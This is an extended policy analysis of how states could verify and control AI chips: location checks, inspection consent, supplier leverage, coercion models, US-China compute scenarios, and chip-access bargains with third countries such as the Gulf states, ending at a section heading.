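If every chip could report its location and workload, suppliers could build inspection into the chips before export. Location is easier to verify than workload. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

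*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on AI hardware. It rates each as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requiring research and development, or speculative. Of the six mechanisms it classes as verification, it rates only physical inspection as deployable now.

| Method | Whose consent it needs | Ansari's rating |
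|---|---|---|
| Sales and trade records | Supplier states for exports; the host for chips it makes | Trade data deployable now; chip registry near-term |
| Satellites and intelligence | Nobody | Not rated separately |
| Electricity monitoring | The host and its utilities | Deployable now for coarse detection |
| Location checks by the chip | The chip's designer, and an owner who keeps it online | Near-term in software |
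| Counting operations on the chip | The chip's designer and its government | Requires R&D |
| Cryptographic proof of what a chip computed | The designer, the operator and the host | Requires R&D |
| Inspection of data centres and factories | The host | Deployable now |

The mechanisms that might replace foreign inspectors are therefore the furthest from use. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further along in secret. But a government that wanted to verify a treaty in 2027 would have to send inspectors.

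Verifying computing power in China would require Chinese consent even with better technology. Nvidia can add a location check to its own chips, but only Huawei can add one to its Ascend chips. Foreign inspectors would then have to trust a chip designed by a Chinese company and made in a Chinese factory. Baker and colleagues think extensive design disclosures and physical examination might establish that trust, but both would require China's cooperation.

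### Why a state shut out of supply might refuse

A government usually accepts inspectors because it gets something in return or fears losing something. Suppliers that have already cut it off are offering nothing and have little left to take away. Inspection would also reveal to foreigners a Chinese chip factory's yields, its methods, and which imported machines and parts it still depends on. The United States could use that information to tighten its controls.

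A standard condition for deterrence, which Parshall takes from a textbook on inspection, makes the problem clearer. A rational government breaks a rule if

*P* < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

where *P* is its chance of being caught. Suppose a secret AI project is worth $10 billion to a government, and discovery would cost it $90 billion in lost access to chips and machines. Inspectors can deter it with a detection rate above 10%. If suppliers have already withheld $80 billion of that trade, the remaining penalty is $10 billion, and inspectors need a detection rate above 50%. Denial thus uses up part of the threat that would make weak verification good enough, just when it gives the government a reason to keep inspectors out.

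This argument applies most strongly to a total cut-off, and no major country faces one. China still buys less advanced Nvidia chips, DUV machines, spare parts and servicing, so suppliers could threaten to stop those sales if it refused inspection. But they can make that threat only while they are still selling. The MATCH Act's limits on machine sales and servicing would weaken China's chip industry, but would also leave suppliers with less to withhold or to offer in exchange for inspection. Baker and colleagues list harsher penalties, including sanctions and military attacks. Those might frighten a small country, but a threat to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe.

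Another reply is that outsiders can watch without permission and treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation offers a precedent for presuming a violation when a state will not cooperate. But a refusal is weaker evidence when innocent states often refuse too, and a regime that relies on denying states chips could make such refusals common. Suppose 20% of states have hidden chips and all of those refuse inspection. If 10% of the innocent states also refuse, a refusal raises the probability of hidden chips from 20% to 71%. If suppliers have shut out so many states that 80% of the innocent ones refuse, it raises the probability only to 24%.

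The most promising reply is that governments may want inspection for their own safety. A government that fears an AI catastrophe benefits from verification even if it never buys another foreign chip, because it can demand the same access to its rivals' data centres. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that a shared danger can lead even enemies to cooperate fairly quickly. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive checks today but might if they saw such checks as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe.

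This reply gives up the claim that consent is unnecessary. It also depends on governments believing that the limit is about safety. Chinese officials who have spent years under controls designed to preserve an American lead would have good reason to suspect that inspection served the same purpose. The START treaties are only a partial precedent, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had controlled the other's supply of missiles.

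### China and third countries

The argument from refusal applies mainly to China. Chinese factories make new chips every year that no foreign company has recorded, and only China can let inspectors into those factories. Smuggled chips are currently a larger source of uncertainty, but suppliers can reduce smuggling themselves, and the chips already in China will age. As China's domestic output grows, more of the information outsiders need will be inside its factories.

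Third countries import nearly all their AI chips, so outsiders can start from a fairly good count even if the government refuses to help. If a country had bought 50,000 chips and the records were accurate to within 2%, up to 1,000 could be missing from the count. In 100 days those could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which exceeds only the strictest of the proposed limits. Suppliers can also respond to a refusal by withholding the next delivery, which matters much more to a country that makes no chips of its own.

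Resale makes the count less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had not traced 4.5 million leading chips to a particular company. They attribute about 1.1 million of these to China and 3.4 million to owners elsewhere, many of whom are probably ordinary small companies. Each chip's maker recorded its first sale, so investigators can start there, but they need local officials to trace the chip further.

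Third countries would lose this advantage if they bought Chinese chips in large numbers. Huawei would hold the sales records, so American officials would need China's help to find out how many chips Malaysia or Egypt had.

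## How quickly supplier leverage declines

Suppliers' leverage over a country is the share of its usable AI computing power that they could withdraw. That share depends on how much time they have, because they can end a rental in minutes but need years to run down the country's own stock of chips.

### What suppliers could withdraw, and when

Rented computing power is the easiest to take away. The Institute for Progress estimates that China rents more than a fifth of its computing power overseas. This would give suppliers leverage of at least 20% on the first day if every operator obeyed an order to cut off access. An operator in Virginia would have to obey, but one in Malaysia might not do so without pressure from its own government.

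Withholding future chips works more slowly. Let *g* be the factor by which a country's stock would grow each year if supplies continued, and *m* the share of its new chips that comes from abroad. If suppliers stop selling, then after *t* years the country has lost this share of the computing power it would otherwise have had:

leverage = *m* × (1 − 1 ÷ *g*ᵗ)

If suppliers cut off a country that imports all its chips and doubles its stock every year, its stock would be 50% smaller after one year than it would otherwise have been, and 75% smaller after two. If it made half its new chips at home, the shortfalls would be 25% and 37.5%. The growth rate matters as much as the import share. If the country imported all its chips but expanded its stock by only 20% a year, the shortfall after one year would be just 17%. Suppliers therefore have the most leverage during a building boom and lose some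 of it when the boom ends.

The formula leaves out ageing, which adds to the loss. It also treats domestically made chips as safe from supplier pressure, but many Chinese chips are printed on machines that still need servicing by ASML.

Disabling installed chips would be far more powerful, since it could immediately give suppliers close to 100% leverage over an importing country, but suppliers can't do it yet. Ansari rates hardware off-switches and remote disablement as needing research and development, and the political feasibility of remote disablement as speculative. On the timeline Ansari cites for on-chip mechanisms, off-switches would become widespread only between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, even if chipmakers started now. Editing thousands of chips individually to remove the switches would probably cost a hostile state too much. But buyers who know a foreign government can switch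 off their chips have a strong reason to look for other chips.

### Models of coercion and dependence

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) formally models that reaction. The players are a dominant country (the hegemon), the governments of other countries, and firms that use inputs the hegemon controls. The other governments move first, and can subsidise a home alternative or restrict the use of the hegemon's product. The hegemon then demands payments, trade restrictions or political concessions, and threatens to cut off any firm that refuses.

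A firm complies with the hegemon's demands only if it would lose more by losing access. The hegemon's power is therefore the gap between what a firm is worth with access and without it. Suppose a country's firms are worth 100 with access and 40 without. The hegemon can demand up to 60, which leaves the country with 40. If the government can raise the firms' value without access from 40 to 80 by spending 10, it should, because the hegemon can then demand at most 20, which leaves the country with 70 after the spending.

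If the hegemon makes a binding promise never to demand more than 25, the country keeps 75 without spending anything, so it doesn't build the alternative, and the hegemon collects 25 instead of 20. These numbers are only an illustration, but Clayton and colleagues also conclude that a hegemon can gain power by limiting its own coercion, for example through an international organisation. Without such a promise, every other country in their basic model cuts itself off completely, which leaves them all worse off than if there were neither coercion nor defences against it.

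Power in the model also rises steeply as the hegemon nears full control of an input. If a buyer spends a share *s* on one supplier and loses it, a standard production function gives the fraction of the input that the same money still buys:

remaining fraction = (1 − *s*)^(1 ÷ (ε − 1))

Here ε measures how easily the buyer can substitute one supplier's product for another's. With ε = 3, losing a supplier with a 95% share leaves 22%, while losing one with an 85% share leaves 39%. Moving a tenth of purchases to other suppliers therefore raises the amount left after a cut-off by nearly three-quarters, but reducing the share from 55% to 45% raises it by only about a tenth. A country that buys all its accelerators from American firms could in principle gain a good deal of security from a modest order of Huawei chips if Huawei could expand the order in an emergency, which it probably couldn't do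 at present.

The paper's worked example is financial services, and chips differ from them in ways that should slow the decline in leverage. The basic model assumes identical governments that each have a home alternative, but few third countries could justify building a chip factory. Only the hegemon can make threats in the model, so it has no equivalent of China's restrictions on rare earths.

A bigger mismatch is that the hegemon in the model wants concessions and leaves access open to anyone who grants them, while the United States mostly wants China not to have the best chips at all. Promising China restraint would therefore mean giving up much of the policy. The model fits Malaysia better, because Washington wants a specific concession from it, policing, and would sell chips to get it.

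Yoon and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Ansari, model export controls on a rival nation as a game. A government sets the controls, its firms bear the cost of complying, and the rival can respond with evasion or innovation. In the model, controls that are too lenient allow persistent evasion, while excessively strict ones can backfire by prompting innovation that speeds up the rival's industry. The best results come from calibrated enforcement at a cost the firms can manage.

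A simple curve (not taken from Yoon and colleagues) shows what that result depends on. Suppose strictness *x* runs from 0 to 1, and the rival imports 100 × (1 − *x*) chips and makes 80 × *x*² at home. It has 100 chips with no controls, about 69 when *x* is 0.625, and 80 with total controls. Past 0.625, further tightening adds more home production than it removes in imports. But if the rival could make only 40 × *x*² chips, its total would keep falling, reaching 40 at full strictness. Whether controls can be too strict therefore depends on how strongly home production responds, which is an empirical question. The curve also ignores timing. Strict controls have an advantage at first because imports can stop years before new factories open.

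Park (2021), in *A Model of the Chip War*, finds a different weakness, which is that blocking sales at a chokepoint gives less productive firms that could not compete before a reason to enter the market. Unless nearly all the existing firms and the newcomers cooperate, the sanction fails, helping foreign firms and harming domestic ones. This fits etching machines, where Chinese toolmakers have won customers, but so far not EUV, where no second-best firm was ready to enter. Entry also makes the sanction depend on the newcomers' governments.

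### Rhodium's scenarios for 2027 and 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how two American policies would change the balance of computing power with China. It measures that balance by dividing the computing power installed in the United States by all the computing power available to Chinese firms, which includes what they rent as well as the chips inside China.

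Under the transactional policy, President Trump lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large US cloud companies. Under the strict policy, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. The strict policy widens the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12 times. After that, Chinese chip production matters increasingly.

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
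|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times (the peak) | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the American stock in 2030 is 100 units, the ratios give Chinese firms 20 units under the transactional policy, or 33 with strong domestic production. Under the strict policy, they have 6 or 20. Strong domestic production adds 13 or 14 units under either policy, and the transactional policy adds about as much. These figures are rough, because they assume that the American stock is equal in all four cases and because a published gap of 3 could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5. But they suggest that the scenarios vary Chinese production separately from American policy.

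Estimates from the Institute for Progress (IFP) vary much more with export policy. IFP estimated that if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, it would obtain 31 times as much computing power as China. Approving exports of the B30A, an Nvidia chip that costs only about 20% more than the company's best chip for the same performance, would cut that ratio to less than 4. If other American firms also sold comparable chips as freely as possible, China would obtain slightly more computing power than the United States. These estimates compare the computing power each country would gain in 2026, while Rhodium Group compares total stocks, which change more slowly.

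Both sets of figures rest on an uncertain starting point. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If all were H100s, at about 1.3 kilowatts each including cooling, that would be roughly 1.2 million chips, towards the upper end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips. Part of their evidence is that China's customs records show 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan's own records do. Servers shipped from Taiwan through Malaysia produce this gap because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first. The category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 in the Malaysian and Indonesian figures suggest AI hardware.

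### Would a backfire cancel the gain?

The critics claim that strict American controls cause China to produce more. Rhodium's figures can be used to test an extreme version of this claim, in which strictness alone turns weak Chinese production into strong production. The gap in 2030 would then be about 5 times under either a strict policy with strong production or a transactional policy with weak production. In 2027, it would be 12 times under the strict policy and 7 times under the transactional one.

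The strict policy looks even better if the backfire is only partial. If strictness caused only half the difference between weak and strong production, Chinese firms would have about 13 units in 2030 under the strict policy, compared with 20 under the transactional policy. If China reached strong production whatever Washington did, they would have 20 units under the strict policy and 33 under the transactional one. Within Rhodium's range, then, a backfire can at worst cancel the strict policy's advantage by 2030.

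The range could be wrong. A frightened Chinese government might push production beyond Rhodium's optimistic case, although known bottlenecks in memory and lithography make this hard by 2030. Liu and colleagues found a surge in Chinese suppliers' patents, but patents do not show how many chips China can make. China may also have to make more chips just to avoid falling further behind. According to the Hudson Institute, Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. If that ratio doubled, Huawei would need to make twice as many chips to supply the same fraction of Nvidia's computing power.

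A more serious problem is that suppliers can have very different amounts of leverage even when the gap is the same. Under the transactional policy with weak production, around 14 of China's 20 units in 2030 would come from access that the strict policy forbids. Much of that would be rented from American cloud companies, so Washington could end it at once. Under the strict policy with strong production, about 14 units would come from Chinese factories instead. Suppliers could withdraw roughly 70% of China's computing power in the first case, minus any H200s already in China, and under 30% in the second. These figures exclude what suppliers could achieve slowly by refusing to service machines.

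The best argument for the transactional policy is that the United States could, in principle, rent compute to China for years, then cut it off and widen the gap from 5 towards 17 times overnight. But Chinese developers would keep every model they had trained in the meantime, and the American government would have to impose the cutoff over the objections of companies earning money from the rentals. Beijing would also anticipate the cutoff. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, that expectation leads a government to build its own supply, and China is already discouraging companies from relying on American chips.

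Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either approach. That could combine the disadvantages of both, as China would keep building its own industry while the United States kept changing the rules on the rentals and sales that give it leverage.

### Is there a limited window?

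Much of the policy disagreement is about when a lead in computing power will matter most. Rhodium Group centres this disagreement on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. Companies have used AI for small parts of this work, such as writing code, for years. Full recursive self-improvement, in which models would build their successors without human help, is not yet possible.

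On one side, Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argue, by Rhodium Group's account, that full AI self-improvement may be only months away. The United States therefore has limited time to use its lead and could lose it to China if it delays tightening controls. Amodei also wants speed limits on frontier development because he considers the technology dangerous. On this view, the United States could safely slow down only if China did too, so caution at home depends on strict controls.

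Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia reinstated as chief executive on 23 November after he resigned earlier that month (CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still set to testify before Congress next week* (2026)), is on the other side. He sees self-improvement as a normal step in AI development. In his view, tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and waste the chance to keep it dependent on American computing power. Both men's companies have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

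If the decisive period is 2027, Rhodium's figures support Amodei's case more than Huang's. A 12-fold gap is much better for the leader than a 7-fold one, and China could not build anything in response in time. If AI progresses more gradually into the 2030s, China's dependence becomes more valuable because suppliers would have years to use it. Huang would then be right only if China accepted dependence and Washington were willing to exploit it, and recent events give little support to either assumption.

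The dependence argument also has a commercial version. A Lawfare article cites Federal Reserve research showing that chip controls cut the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion, and argues that firms with a smaller market invest less in the research behind their lead. The reasoning is sound, but the effect is probably weak during the present shortage. The article recommends pairing the controls with an industrial policy.

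Barnett is concerned with a different window, the period in which governments can still restrain AI at all. The regime he has in mind depends on an agreement between the United States and China, so an American lead would not help if gaining it destroyed the trust needed for mutual inspection. Still, he agrees with the hawks on keeping production concentrated, and would allow chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to comply with future verification. He would also steer small buyers towards cloud services, which would keep chips in a few large data centres.

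He argues that governments should act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Governments don't know how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. Tracking hardware now costs relatively little, while a government that waits for clear evidence may get it too late to act. This argument is persuasive for cheap measures such as chip registries, but less so for cutting off a country's supply, which uses up leverage.

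### How better algorithms weaken control over chips

Suppliers could keep every chokepoint and still lose much of their ability to prevent dangerous AI, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less. Barnett classes this progress as almost impossible to reverse. If better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor *a* each year, a developer with a fraction of the leader's computing power can match what the leader does today after a delay of

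years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(*a*)

If *a* is 3, the bottom of Barnett's range, a fivefold gap in computing power delays the follower by about a year and a half, and a 17-fold gap by about two years and seven months. If *a* is 60, the top of the range, the delays are less than five months and just over eight months. On these assumptions, the best and worst results of the strict policy differ by between four and 13 months of delay. The calculation assumes that the gap in total computing power is also the gap in what each side can use for one model. It also assumes that the follower learns new methods as soon as the leader does. If companies kept those methods secret, the delays would be longer.

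In a race, better algorithms don't necessarily help the country with fewer chips catch up, because the leader can use them too and move further ahead. A safety regime is harder to maintain because it must keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, and the computing power needed to reach that level keeps falling.

The 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unregistered could perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year at 40% of their top speed, or around 1/2,500 of the computation used to train Grok 4. If training efficiency improves threefold each year, their owner could start a one-year run about seven years from now and produce a model as capable as Grok 4. If it improves sixtyfold each year, the wait before starting would be less than two years.

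Cheaper hardware makes costs fall faster. If chips also deliver 40% more computing power per dollar each year, a threefold annual gain from algorithms becomes a 4.2-fold annual fall in cost. A project that costs $1 billion today would then cost $10 million in a little over three years. No third country would have to build a chip factory, and the project could use older chips that suppliers no longer restrict.

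Other techniques weaken the link between large data centres and capable models. Ansari cites work showing that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used in the model's original training. Developers can also use distillation to transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are well short of the frontier, and it is unclear whether training spread over many sites can keep up with it. But even moderate progress would be a problem for a regime that depends on finding a single large data centre.

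The gap between the number of chips needed to train a model and the number needed to run it is even wider. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. If a developer released a dangerous model, or someone stole it, suppliers could stop people from running it only by controlling small groups of chips all over the world, most of them sold years earlier. The company or country that trained the model would no longer matter much, and withholding new chips would do almost nothing.

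Barnett's proposed regime therefore restricts research as well as chips. He thinks governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would need to limit work on better algorithms and distributed training. If they slowed the annual improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the owner of the 16 chips would have to wait about 19 years instead of seven. Limiting research is less difficult than it sounds because the number of people who can advance the frontier is still fairly small, although that would change if AI systems did the research themselves. But researchers can move to a country that refuses to take part, and ASML and TSMC cannot stop them from working there.

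## Offering chip access in exchange for cooperation

Supplier states' leverage shrinks with time, so they may do better to trade some of it for cooperation while other countries still need their chips. A supplier would promise a third country reliable access, and in return the third country would admit inspectors, police resale or regulate its own AI companies. This bargain lies somewhere between force and free consent, because the third country can refuse, but only by giving up chips it can't easily get elsewhere.

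### Who could import under the Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield has worked out the most detailed version of this exchange. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check which countries met them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Members of the Secure Chips Agreement could then export large quantities of leading AI chips only to countries that had passed. Small orders and ordinary chips would mostly be exempt, and a country that failed could qualify later by fixing the problem.

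To pass, a country would have to track its leading chips and regulate the companies that train the most powerful models. A developer planning a training run above a threshold (10²⁶ operations was the usual figure when Belfield wrote) would have to notify its government first and, in time, submit a risk assessment. The developer would also have to protect the model from theft and let independent testers examine it. Owners of large data centres would report how customers use their machines.

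Belfield expects suppliers to build up to this in four phases:

1. Each leading chip gets a unique identifier, and sellers report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. The last recorded holder becomes responsible for a missing chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add features to the chips, such as location checks and limits on how many can work together.
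4. Suppliers refuse large orders from countries that have not joined the agency.

Auditors can rely on small random checks because anyone diverting chips for a large training run would need to take many of them. If 1% of a country's registered chips were missing, auditors who tried to locate 300 registered chips chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

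Suppliers could start the registry without asking any third country. They would need host governments to cooperate from the second phase, because the audits extend to data centres. Belfield thinks many governments would join because they fear unsafe AI, or because they don't want their own rules undercut by a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven. Once the regime existed, countries would also have a reason to join "whether they initially agreed with it or not", since they would want to keep buying chips.

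One of the objections Belfield lists is that the agreement would encourage smuggling, methods that need less computing power, and domestic chip programmes. He replies that export controls create these incentives anyway, that smuggling is small in scale, and that independent supply is years if not decades away. This reply was reasonable in September 2024, but smugglers may since have brought more than a million H100-equivalents into China. The reply is also weaker for third countries than for China. Brazil, for example, had little reason to look for other suppliers in 2024, and a new threat to refuse it chips would have given it one.

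Another objection is that the agreement would antagonise China. Belfield answers that it would at least offer China a way to regain access, which the export controls did not. He adds that critics should compare his proposal with those controls, because bipartisan support would keep them in place for the foreseeable future. Fifteen months later, President Trump approved sales of the H200 to China, so support for the controls was weaker than it had seemed.

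### Sharing benefits as well as chips

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a similar bargain that offers members more. They would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and work together to keep non-members from obtaining dangerous systems. The sharing is meant to compensate countries for the other two commitments. It could take the form of cheap access to finished models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, training for local experts, or cash.

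O'Keefe wants the countries that would receive these benefits to lead in deciding what the benefits should be. He notes that many people in the Global South think the nuclear regime's benefit-sharing fell short of its promises, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. The importing countries Belfield describes, by contrast, mostly get permission to keep buying chips they were already buying.

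However, O'Keefe also wants the benefits to be "robust to their defection", meaning that a country shouldn't be able to break the agreement and keep the chips and models. The easiest way to achieve this is to offer things that the supplier can take back. The supplier can end access to a model over the internet in minutes, which makes such access very safe for the supplier but gives the recipient reason to distrust it. Cash is hard to take back, but a recipient that breaks the agreement gains no dangerous hardware from it. A package with more cash and training and less revocable access might be more attractive to recipients without being much riskier for suppliers, though it would cost taxpayers more.

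### What the United States has offered

The bargains the United States has made are narrower than either proposal. The Gulf states have received the most specific promises. Washington began requiring licences for advanced chips sold to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar in October 2023. In May 2025 President Trump announced AI partnerships in the region. Under the preliminary terms reported at the time, the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies' data centres there. The Emirati government promised to align its security rules with American ones, to guard against the diversion of chips, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates.

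Approvals took longer than the announcements suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300-class chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, subject to security and reporting conditions. G42's limit was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year it had reportedly been due to receive. The authorisations set upper limits, so they don't show how many chips arrived. Microsoft did report chips in place that month, saying it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the Emirates, or only about 7,000 H100s. But it had shipped them under licences from the Biden administration, so they don't show that the new partnership delivered anything.

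On 23 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a deal with Qatar, promising licences for up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026; "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI). Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company, QAI, and 200,000 for American operators. The total is six times the number of H100s that the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-tier country buy through 2027 without special approval. Qatar has accepted rules on physical and remote access and checks on customers' identities, which the department says are similar to those in its earlier deals in the region. BIS will monitor compliance.

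The American AI Exports Program promises less. President Trump created it by executive order in July 2025 to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models, security and applications. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 groups of companies on 16 November 2026 and has renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American diplomats will offer the packages from a "menu" and that selected packages get faster licence reviews. A second phase, for single deals, opened to applications on 30 November.

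The programme does not guarantee a buyer any chips, because a selected package may still fail to get an export licence or financing (International Trade Administration, *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, 2026). The programme's conditions also fall mainly on sellers, who must keep Chinese companies out of the package and are expected to use mostly American hardware. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use the programme as statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway.

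Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure AI supply chains, is broader and vaguer. The United States and six partners launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. By June 2026 it had 24 members, and 35 countries had endorsed a related statement on AI policy, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). The EU also signed up that month. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that ten countries signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November, proposing five working groups. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Taiwan, where TSMC is based, were not among the ten. The State Department has announced plans for a $250 million fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or officials had spent.

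| Offer | Security terms | Chips promised | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Alignment with US security rules, protection against diversion, reporting | Reportedly up to 500,000 a year; 35,000 authorised for G42 in November 2025 | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s at Microsoft by November 2025, under earlier licences |
| Saudi Arabia | Security and reporting conditions | 35,000 authorised for Humain in November 2025 | Authorisation sets only a ceiling |
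| Qatar | Physical and remote access rules, customer checks, BIS monitoring | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | Deal announced on 23 November 2026 |
| AI Exports Program | Set by each package; no Chinese participants | No fixed number | First packages selected on 16 November 2026 |
| Pax Silica | Working group on technology security | No fixed number | None under the declaration itself |

These terms would do little for a safety regime. They protect chips from theft, resale and unapproved users, but the conditions the Commerce Department lists for Qatar would not stop QAI from training a dangerous model itself. The Pax Silica statement on AI policy even commits its signatories to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, said governments should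 not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026)).

The United States is already using its leverage over chips to obtain investment, alignment against China and light regulation. If it later asked Gulf governments to accept limits on AI training as well, they could fairly object that they had already made concessions in exchange for their chips.

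### Does a bargain made under dependence count as consent?

Philosophers often distinguish an offer from a threat by asking whether refusing would leave someone worse off than they would be under some baseline, so the answer depends on the baseline chosen. The Gulf deals are offers compared with 2024, because they let in chips that might not have received a licence, but compared with early 2023 they return part of a freedom to buy that the United States had taken away. The licence requirement that Singapore now faces is closer to a threat on either comparison, even if Washington eventually grants Singapore trusted access.

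A more useful test is whether the buyer could shape the terms. The Emirates clearly had bargaining power, since it could offer money, land and power for data centres, and American companies wanted to build there. Helberg calls Pax Silica a "two-way street" between the United States and its members, and that may be true of its projects. But in August ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reported that the State Department had prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories of June's non-binding statement that they must choose between the American coalition and a Chinese one. A signatory that received that letter would have reason to feel that the terms had changed without its agreement.

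The supplier's own obligations matter too. Under the agreement Belfield proposes, the United States would have to regulate its own AI developers and submit to the same agency, which would benefit other countries even if they never bought another chip. The Gulf deals impose no comparable limits on American developers. Qatar has to show BIS that it is keeping its promises, but it gets no right to inspect American data centres in return.

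The hardest test is what the buyer would do if it had another source of chips. G42 once worked closely with Huawei. In December 2023 its chief executive said that it could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company four months later. This is real cooperation, but it looks like Hurd's calculated self-interest. A buyer with that motive will keep to the terms while

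value of American access − cost of the terms > value of the alternative

Suppose American chips are worth $10 billion to a country and complying with the terms attached to them costs it $2 billion. The deal is then worth $8 billion, so the country stays in it if Chinese chips would be worth only $3 billion. If better Chinese chips would be worth $9 billion, the country leaves unless Washington improves the offer.

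India's Tarapur nuclear plant shows that a supplier's conditions can outlast a change of supplier. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply the plant with fuel for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and four years later Congress barred nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. India refused to open its other sites, and in 1982 France agreed to take over the fuel supply. Inspections at Tarapur continued, largely because France insisted on them too. If a country replaced Nvidia with Huawei, China would probably be much less interested in enforcing American conditions.

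These bargains count as cooperation, which a governance regime can use whatever the motive, but they are poor evidence that the cooperating governments accept its rules. A rule that has to outlast the suppliers' technological lead will need some support from governments that no longer depend on their chips.

### Why a revocable promise is worth little

Tarapur also illustrates a problem for the buyer, since a 30-year promise of fuel lasted less than 20 years. A country deciding whether to rely on American chips has to estimate the chance *r* that it will lose access in any given year. Over *n* years, its chance of losing access at some point is

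*q* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If the yearly chance is 10%, the chance over five years is 41%. A promise that lowers the yearly chance to 8% reduces the five-year chance only to 34%. In the earlier example, Chinese chips would cost a smaller country an extra $1 billion and prevent a $4 billion loss, so switching pays when the five-year chance, *q*, exceeds 25%. To keep that country as a customer, the promise would have to lower the yearly chance to about 5.6%, which a friendly statement is unlikely to do.

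Singapore had particular reason to doubt American promises in November 2026. It signed the San Francisco declaration on the 15th, and the next day BIS announced the new licence rule, with Singapore on its list of five countries. The Commerce Department unveiled its menu of AI exports that same day. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), BIS issued the rule without advance notice or public comment. Membership of Pax Silica did not keep Singapore off the list, though it may have helped the country get talks on trusted access so quickly.

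Access to models can disappear just as fast. According to Lawfare, the US government used export controls in 2026 to shut off access to Anthropic's latest models and restored it 18 days later. The article argues that American policy swings between strict and lax because controls now hurt the companies that the country's technological lead depends on. If so, a new president would not necessarily make policy stable.

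Some changes in US policy have favoured buyers. The United States abandoned the Diffusion Rule's caps, and since May 2025 it has extended its offers in the Gulf. American companies earn a great deal from these sales and lobby to keep them. But a buyer planning to spend billions on data centres has to worry about a single bad decision, even if most changes are in its favour.

Loosening controls on other countries can weaken a bargain too. A government that accepts audits in return for good chips gains less from the deal if its neighbour, or China, can buy similar chips without accepting audits.

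### What it would cost to bind the supplier

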